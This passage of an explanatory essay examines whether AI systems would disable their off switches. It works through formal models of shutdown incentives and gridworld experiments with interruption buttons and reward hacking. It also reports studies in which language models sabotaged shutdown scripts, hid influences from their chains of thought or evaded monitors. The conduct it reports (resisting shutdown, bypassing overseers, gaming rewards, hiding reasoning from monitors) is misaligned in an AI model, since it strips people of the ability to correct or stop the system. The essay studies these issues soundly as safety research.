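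The calculation assumes that manipulation harms only the overseers, and that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare. Clark gives no evidence for the second assumption. The first is false on theories of welfare that hold that unaccountable power harms everyone subject to it. The whole calculation fails if the agent must never violate autonomy, even for a greater benefit. But Clark's general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the weight competing with the goal comes only from adding up harm, it can be tiny when a few people hold the switch on behalf of everyone else.

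### A robot that doubts its instructions

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that, unlike Clark's settled agent, does not treat every intervention as a loss. Russell was a co-author, and the game formalizes the remedy he described in *Scientific American*.

The robot aims to do whatever is good for its owner but is unsure whether a particular action would be good for her. It moves first and has three choices. It can act without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

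Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. She knows which, and the robot doesn't. If she never makes a mistake, the robot's choices come out as follows:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | +10 | 0 | 7 |

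Waiting is better than acting by 6 points on average, because the owner blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do damage, and a 30% chance of losing 20 points lowers the average by 0.3 × 20 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by waiting and learns from the human's decision whether the action is good, so a rational robot never has reason to bypass her.

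This robot has no competing weight. It leaves the switch alone because it calculates that disabling it would not help. Doubt about the goal therefore prevents the instrumental inference, whereas a competing weight would outweigh it. Because the robot never makes that inference, the game is not a counterexample to the claim that a goal, a world model and the inference are enough for danger.

Human error can bring it back. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She now lets a good action through with probability 1 − e, which contributes 7(1 − e), and lets a bad one through with probability e, which contributes −6e. Waiting is worth

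7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e.

Acting at once is still worth 1, so waiting no longer has an advantage when e reaches 6/13, or about 46 per cent. If her decisions are no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 0.5 and the robot gains 0.5 by bypassing her. Only a competing weight of at least 0.5 would then stop it from doing so.

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for its owner's approval. If it knows that an action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts at once or waits for an owner who never errs. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth only 10(1 − e), so the robot does better to bypass her however rarely she errs. A nearly certain robot has little more reason to wait. Suppose the action is worth −20 if it is bad. If the chance that it is good is 70 per cent, waiting is better as long as the owner's error rate is below about 46 per cent. If the chance is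 99 per cent, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, so the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

Sometimes the robot would be right to bypass the human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also modeled human error more realistically, with people making mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* relied on particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

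The most important condition is that the robot sees a connection between the owner's decision and the value of the action. If it thinks she presses the switch at random, waiting gives it only a fraction of the 1 point it would get by acting. The coffee robot in the first formula treats q as this kind of random hazard and does not consider why its owner might want to stop it.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. In their game, the owner is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and decide for itself. The researchers also assume that the robot's goal is to serve its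 owner, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

### Counting goals

These models start from an agent with a particular kind of goal. Another approach is to ask what holds for *most* goals. The best-known result of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

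Suppose a robot must end up permanently in one of four states: the café, the kitchen, the garden or shutdown. It can accept shutdown now or go on to whichever of the other three it likes best. Shutdown comes first in only six of the 24 possible rankings of these states, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for three quarters of the rankings. Because shutdown has three alternatives, the robot prefers one of them under most rankings, even if it has no wish to survive and no dislike of the person at the switch.

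The theorem defines "most" more precisely. It takes any single reward function, such as 10 for the café, 3 for the kitchen, 2 for the garden and 0 for shutdown, and considers every way of shuffling those numbers among the states. Most versions favour an option, in this sense, if at least as many favour it as favour its rival. The result holds for any starting reward function, provided that the outcomes available through the favoured option include, roughly, a matching copy of those available through its rival. Shutdown is a single state that the robot cannot leave, so almost any environment in which the robot could settle in several other states meets this symmetry condition.

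Turner and colleagues illustrate their result about shutdown with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays on a "game over" screen, whereas a living player can reach thousands of other states or loops and remain there. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions in the game, even though hardly any of them resemble its real score. The result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, and so ignore anything they earn before settling into a final state or loop. It does not cover a robot that cares only about the next ten minutes.

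Counting each shuffled version equally is a second kind of symmetry, and it is much more doubtful. The share of possible goals that have some property is not the probability that an AI system will have such a goal. If developers deliberately pick one of the six rankings that put shutdown first, the other eighteen are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

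They also show that the option that gives an agent more power can be the worse choice for most goals. They define power as the average value an agent could achieve across many goals. In one of their examples, going north gives the robot more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3). But when the rewards are random, north-east is the better choice two times out of three, because going north is a detour for most goals.

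Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Clark reports that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 from optimal policies to any decision rule whose goal can be changed by adjusting a parameter. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) studied learned goals. They assumed that training leaves an agent with some goal that fits the rewards it received, and argued mathematically, without an experiment, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad, who doubts that any of these theorems supports the case for catastrophe, notes that most of them build on Turner and colleagues' model. The theorems' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent proofs would be.

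### Would a random agent want to survive?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considered an agent with randomly chosen desires. According to Clark, Gallow found that such an agent is biased towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later. He found no such bias towards staying alive, and concluded that we should not give "better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival.

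A small change to the four-outcome example shows how the odds can fall that far. Suppose the robot can leave a note before accepting shutdown, so that afterwards its owner fetches the coffee, a neighbour does, or nobody does. There are now three shutdown outcomes and three others, and a shutdown outcome comes first in half of all the rankings. The odds have changed only because we describe what happens after shutdown in more detail.

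Clark replies that his argument doesn't use random goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep running, shutdown makes success less likely, however common such goals are. But his claim then covers only those goals. Clark excludes goals that an agent can achieve by delegating or by starting a process that no longer needs it, and a robot that can leave a note may have one of these.

Tarsney comes closer to defending the survival claim. He gives his random agent a finite series of choices and chance events, and puts three conditions on its goals: no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, every way of scoring the outcomes is possible, and the agent prefers at least one outcome to another. He measures power by the range of *lotteries* the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

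A random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and more. If the first option expands the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent can't act, so it has only one lottery left. A surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and usually has others to choose from.

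This treats being off and being on but idle as the same outcome, whereas the example with the note treats them as different. It also requires that the agent give up nothing to survive. Disabling the switch takes the coffee robot time, so it can't keep every possibility it had before. Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve such trade-offs, so real options will rarely satisfy his conditions exactly.

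He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

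Tarsney briefly considers agents with an aversion to seeking power, which would weigh against their other reasons for seeking it. If the aversion were strong enough, an agent might refuse even an option that increased its power in every way. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the overall tendency to seek power could remain. That seems right for an agent drawn at random, but it poorly describes a system whose developers have trained it to respect limits, although their training may not have worked.

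Seeking power isn't always a threat to other people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any of the others proposes, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking policy disempowers others, so their theorem doesn't prove that gaining power leads to harm.

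### Preferences with gaps

These models all assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about agents that act on such rankings, and has proposed building an agent that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the theorem, which applies when an agent can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. The assumptions it lists are fairly ordinary principles of rational choice:

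- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of something better.
- It satisfies a weakened form of the standard independence axiom, on which mixing the same third prospect into two options doesn't reverse their order.
- It plans by working backwards from its last choice.

Under the theorem, such an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

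Clark adds that in Thornley's work, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control its off switch. Suppose the coffee robot must give up 0.3 of a coffee, once, to disable the switch, and that its owner would otherwise switch it off permanently with probability 0.2. A robot that cares only about today's coffee leaves the switch alone, because the risk of being switched off loses it only 0.2 of a coffee on average. If it cares equally about the next ten coffees, the average loss is 2 coffees, so it disables the switch.

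Thornley proposes removing the condition that the agent prefers one result to the other. For example, a robot might prefer two coffees to one if it stays on, but have no preference between staying on with a coffee and being off. This gap in its preferences is different from indifference. Adding a biscuit to the option of staying on would make an indifferent robot choose it, because even a small improvement breaks a tie, but a robot with a preference gap may still have no preference.

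The first formula in this section scores a coffee at 1 and a failed errand at 0 and compares everything on that scale, so it can't describe such a robot. With a gap, there is no common scale on which to place shutdown. The robot therefore has no score to gain by disabling its switch, even without a competing weight or doubt about its goal.

A missing preference doesn't by itself make the robot leave the switch alone, though, because an agent that can't rank two options might pick either. The design also needs a rule for choosing between unranked options, and that rule must not give the robot a new reason to interfere. Developers would then have to train a system that actually lacks these preferences, and still lacks them in situations unlike its training.

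### From a theorem to a trained system

Theorems about incentives in these models prove that, under the models' assumptions, an agent can have a reason to disable its off switch without wanting to hurt anyone.

The sufficiency question is harder, because we can't determine w in a real system from the mathematics. Most of the models leave out a separate weight against breaking a constraint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a cost for disabling the switch as a complication that could be added later. Without such a term, we can't use a model to predict what a system will do if it was trained to count violations against an option.

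It is also unclear how well the other assumptions fit. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in real tasks the agent usually can't observe all the relevant information. They don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent system would seek power. Turner has since argued, as Clark notes, that trained policies don't optimise reward. If he is right, then even if most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that most trained systems will avoid it.

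If a real model resists shutdown, its behaviour is consistent with the theorems but may have another cause. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the two studies of self-preservation it reviews can't yet distinguish instrumental reasoning from simpler behaviour triggered by the test scenario.

The inequality suggests a way to distinguish a system that interferes with its off switch to serve its goal from one that is only repeating a familiar story about a robot and its off switch. The first should interfere more often when people are more likely to stop it, less often when interfering would itself set back the goal, and not at all when the task is already finished. There is no particular reason to expect the second to respond to those changes.

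## Whether AI systems can model a constraint and plan around it

The robots in the mathematical models know exactly what their off switch does and can always reach it. A real AI system might not recognise that something, such as an off switch, constrains it. Or it might recognise the constraint, and even work out that getting round it would help, but plan too badly to do so. Either failing would protect the people who imposed the constraint, but only until someone built a more capable system.

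### Avoiding a switch by trial and error

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning programs. In one of them, an agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal. The direct path runs through a square where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted, which freezes it there until the run ends at 100 steps. A button off that path disables the interruption. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step.

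*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world for newer agents, gives the direct path as 8 steps and the detour over the button as 12. An agent that reaches the goal therefore scores 42 by the direct path and 38 by the detour. An interrupted agent loses a point on each of its 100 steps and scores −100. The direct path averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, so taking the detour to disable the interruption gains an average of 38 − (−29) = 67 points.

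Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow learned to ignore the interruptions and take the direct path.

The two programs learn differently from an interruption. A2C estimates the value of its choices from what actually followed them, including the runs in which it froze, so it gives the direct path a very low value. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which values a position by the best action available there, even if the agent was forced to take a different one. Moving on from the interruption square leads to the goal whenever the agent is free to do it, so Rainbow still values the square highly and counts pressing the button as a needless loss of 4 points. For this to work, the researchers had to change Rainbow slightly so that it learned from the action the interruption forced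 on it, not the one it had selected.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had predicted the difference in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They imagined a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if people can interrupt it repeatedly and it still learns to act as though nobody ever would.

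"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behavior that would be best without them. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property, provided that the agent keeps exploring and the interruptions become certain only gradually. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, lacks it. In the example used in the proof, one route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 when they happen at least half the time. Another route, on which nobody can interrupt the agent, is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to take the second route and so escapes human control without disabling an off switch. This can be fixed by having Sarsa learn, after an interruption, from the action it would have chosen itself.

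Omohundro and Bostrom had expected advanced agents to resist shutdown, and Orseau and Armstrong offered their results as a counterexample. They also proved a version for an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment. But they left open whether every algorithm is so easy to modify, and mentioned policy-search methods as an example. These include A2C and most of the methods developers use for reinforcement learning on language models. The remedy also works by keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns, but a language model has read about off switches long before anyone interrupts it.

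A2C lacked the coffee robot's understanding. It learned to use the button because runs that included the button tended to score well, without modelling what the button does. It was closer to Grace's reflex-based tidying robot than to a planner, yet it acted the same way as a planner that had made the instrumental inference. An agent can therefore learn to defeat a constraint without a world model or the instrumental inference.

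### The boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

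DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to a problem with *reward shaping*, the practice of giving an agent points for progress along the way as well as for the final outcome. The extra points changed the best behaviour from finishing the race to going in circles. No rule forbade circling, so the boat broke no constraint. This example of reward hacking required no insight into what the designers wanted.

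So a system without a world model isn't necessarily safe, but it can get away with less, because trial and error finds a loophole only by stumbling on it, usually many times. A2C had a million steps in a world where mistakes hurt nobody. An agent that meets a barrier for the first time, where one clumsy attempt would alert its supervisors, has to predict what will happen before it acts.

### Language models in the same small worlds

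In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the gridworlds to four language models that had no practice in them. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but left out the goal and the scoring.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got the best possible hidden safety score in the off-switch world. Its chain of thought showed that it had mistaken the interruption square, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. It walked straight into the square and concluded after the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up". The score made the model look willing to accept interruption when it had not recognised the interruption at all, and this run doesn't show what the model would have done if it had recognised it.

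In another of the worlds, an agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. After training, A2C and Rainbow took the shortcut when the supervisor was away. All four language models took it whether the supervisor was there or not. The language models' behaviour was bad by the designers' standards, but it wasn't planning around supervision, since a system doing that would have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was present.

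OpenAI's GPT-5-mini showed the other failing in a world with a lake of lava. It correctly identified the lava and the need to go through a gap. In one run, it then moved up while still underneath a lava tile, because its reasoning wrongly put it level with the gap.

These failures are weak evidence about the limits of current systems. The models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and a bare grid of symbols is an unusual way to represent an off switch. The Qwen result is still a useful warning about safety tests, because a model that passes one through misunderstanding may fail it once it understands more.

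### Do language models have a world model?

LeCun has long said that AI systems lack a good enough world model. He told TIME in January 2024 that language models "don't really understand the real world". In a passage of the interview that OODA Loop reprinted, he listed "planning a sequence of actions to reach a goal" among the things no AI system could yet do. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

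LeCun's recent version of the argument is narrower. According to *"AI Godfather" Yann LeCun*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but that most of the real world is much less predictable than language. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no car can drive itself everywhere. He wants systems that learn physical cause and effect and can predict the results of their own actions.

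LeCun also calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight as a large language model does from its training text, IT之家 reported on 30 November. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly words, at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. The child has been awake for some 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total.

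LeCun may well be right that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence, but this matters less here because the constraints on a language-model agent are seldom physical. They are instructions, file permissions, passwords, network filters and programs that log what the agent does. All of these consist of text or code, which LeCun thinks language models handle well. So although his argument is a decent reason to doubt that such a system could physically keep its owner from a switch, it gives little reason to doubt that the system could edit a shutdown script.

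*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) also provides direct evidence that a network trained only on sequences can build an internal model of whatever produced them. The researchers trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but the researchers could read the contents of each square from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. This second result is more important because it shows that the network used the representation. However, Othello is a very small world, and the network had learned nothing else.

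A system that plans around supervision also has to represent its own situation. In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models more than 13,000 questions about such things as what they are and whether they are currently in a test. All the models did better than chance, but even the best was far below the human baseline on some tasks. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people. Newer models have since replaced all the models in both studies. Neither study measured whether a model that can tell a test from real use when asked also acts on the difference.

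### Can they carry out a plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case that language models can't plan. His group tests them on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, and on a disguised version that replaces words like "stack" with unrelated ones. Both versions have the same logic, so a system that can plan should be able to solve both. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the best ordinary language model solved about 63 per cent of the plain puzzles, while none solved even 5 per cent of the disguised ones. This suggests that the models relied much more on familiarity with stories about blocks than on planning.

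The same paper reports results for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model solved 98 per cent of the plain puzzles and 53 per cent of the disguised ones, though it did much worse on problems that needed 20 steps or more. Kambhampati's objection was about ordinary language models, and one of the main pieces of evidence for it weakened within a few months of the new models' arrival.

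Planning also occurs inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The internal features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it then wrote to lead up to that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The model had chosen the final word first and then written a line to reach it. However, the plan covered only one line of verse, and no one was trying to stop the model from carrying it out.

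The most widely used measure for longer plans is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model spends on them.

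In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated a 50 per cent time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had. METR can estimate the 50 per cent point well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Once the model solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends on the few longest ones.

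METR revised its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

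Two reanalyses suggest caution about individual horizon values. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks which take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks which take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times, some of which METR had to estimate because nobody finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 or 23.

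Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that the horizons describe real work at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he points out that a computer can mark benchmark tasks as right or wrong, while work inside a company is messier. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of OpenAI's real research tasks that AI could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

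Getting round a constraint often takes very little planning. A person who knows computers can disable a monitoring script in minutes, which is well within the time horizon of any leading model even if METR's figures are several times too high. Technical barriers also give clear feedback, since a file either opens or it doesn't, and Naam thinks this kind of feedback makes AI systems look more capable in benchmarks than they are. OpenAI's agents got past real technical barriers in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

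A long plan against people who are watching is much harder. If the plan has ten steps and one visible failure ends it, a system that succeeds at each step half the time will complete it about once in a thousand attempts, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will complete it about once in three. Much of the plan is also guesswork about what people will notice and how they will react, which is closer to the judgment tasks in METR's update than to debugging. Kambhampati's and Naam's doubts are therefore a serious reason to doubt that an AI system could cause a catastrophe through a patient, secret plan, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could edit a script without authorisation.

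### What a chain of thought can prove

A model's chain of thought is better evidence that it represented a constraint than of why it acted. Suppose an agent writes that a file is read-only, that the task requires changing it, and that it could give itself permission. The agent has then represented the constraint and stated the instrumental inference. If it then changes the permissions, it is much less clear that the inference caused it to do so.

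Written reasoning sometimes has no effect on the action it accompanies. In Çağatan and Zhao's version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single square that gave points. It wrote in its chain of thought that it had been going back and forth, but kept doing so. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group trained some small models on mazes with worked-out search steps and others on mazes paired with steps from different mazes. The models trained on mismatched steps found solutions about as well as the others. At least in those models, the text before an answer could help without recording how the model reached it.

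A model's chain of thought can also omit information that affected its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the loophole more than 99 per cent of the time, but for most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. A chain of thought that never mentions a constraint is therefore weak evidence that the constraint did not affect the model's behaviour.

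A model's chain of thought is a more reliable record of its reasoning when the model needs it to do the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models hidden tasks that were too hard to do without written steps. The steps then appeared in the chain of thought, where a monitor could find them, and the models needed a lot of help to disguise them. An elaborate plan to get around a constraint is therefore more likely to show up in the chain of thought than a violation that takes one command.

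To find out whether reasoning caused an action, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. On some tasks the answer usually changed, and on others it rarely did. The same method would work on the agent with the read-only file. If the agent still grants itself permission after someone deletes the sentence saying it needs to, or when the file was never read-only, that sentence does not explain what it did.

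## Experiments on shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built an experiment that closely resembles the coffee robot scenario. A language-model agent gets a short job and learns partway through that the computer will shut down before the job is done. The agent can allow the shutdown or prevent it.

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, July 2025) reported Palisade's first results. While working on a set of simple maths problems, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Nobody had told it to allow the shutdown, so it disobeyed no instruction, but it did take away its operators' power to stop it.

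Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus never interfered, with or without the instruction.

A longer paper followed in September 2025, covering 13 models with 1,000 runs per condition. According to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*, eight of the 13 prevented the shutdown at least once when they had no instruction to allow it, and six did so even when instructed to allow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the six, although it had not prevented any shutdowns in July. The two results are compatible, because a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

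The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, prevented the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs without an instruction, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which Thorstad based on the 2026 edition of the paper. An instruction in the user's message cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5. Grok 4 was much harder to move:

| What Palisade told Grok 4 | Runs in which it prevented shutdown |
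|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 93% |
| To allow shutdown | 72% |
| To allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| That allowing it has priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |
| To allow shutdown, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |

### What each variation tests

The successive wordings test whether a model resists because it doesn't know which of two orders comes first. Grok 4's behaviour changed little when it was told that shutdown mattered even at the task's expense, but changed far more when it was told to rank shutdown above everything else. OpenAI's codex-mini also resisted under the middle wording. In the July experiments it prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

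Moving the instruction to the system prompt tests whether the models gave it too little authority. Developers use the system prompt to set a model up before any user writes to it, and OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions above users'. If the models had ignored the instruction only because it came from a user, they should have complied more after the move. They complied less, and Palisade doesn't know why. Some models had explained that they were putting the developer's instructions first, but this result makes that excuse hard to believe.

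Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributed the rise in Grok 4's shutdown resistance from 93 to 97 per cent to the stricter wording. The change in where the instruction was placed is the more likely cause, since the strictest wording reduced the rate to 2 per cent, according to Thorstad.

Palisade also varied the experiment to test for a wish to survive. When it warned the models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would "never run again", all the models it tested resisted substantially more often. When it asked them to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", o3 resisted less but the others didn't change. Schlatter and colleagues thought the warning might have brought out survival-oriented behaviour, but they found the warning unrealistic and suspected that the models recognised it as fiction.

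The models' own explanations are of limited help. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' chains of thought, so Palisade asked the models afterwards what they had done. Many admitted interfering and said they had needed to finish the task. One said it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told to allow it.

### The explanation from ambiguous instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation. They suggested that the models were told both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, and that they put the task first because nobody had made clear which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

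They counted compliance more strictly than Palisade. The model had to go straight to the step that triggered the shutdown, and anything else counted as a failure, even looking around the computer before complying. By that standard, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of episodes when it had no instruction about shutdown. Not all the failures were sabotage, since the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. Telling it in advance to allow a shutdown raised compliance to 84 per cent, and telling it that this instruction took precedence over all others raised it to 100 per cent.

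The researchers then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and compliance stayed at 100 per cent. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 episodes each, with or without the threat of replacement. When there are no failures in n runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. That limit is 0.3 per cent for Gemini and 0.6 per cent for the OpenAI models, and even rates that low would matter for a system that people use millions of times.

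A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tested both sides of the dispute on o4-mini. With Palisade's code and an instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs in Palisade's own experiment. With DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

DeepMind changed the order of priority in its wording and also told the model to comply by continuing to request the next problem. It added this instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, having interpreted a shutdown as requiring this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearing up confusion about how to comply.

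Another control experiment reveals more about motive. The researchers used the original instructions again but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, as LeCun's robot would after delivering the coffee. A model that wanted to stay on for its own sake should still have objected, unless it gave even more weight to following instructions.

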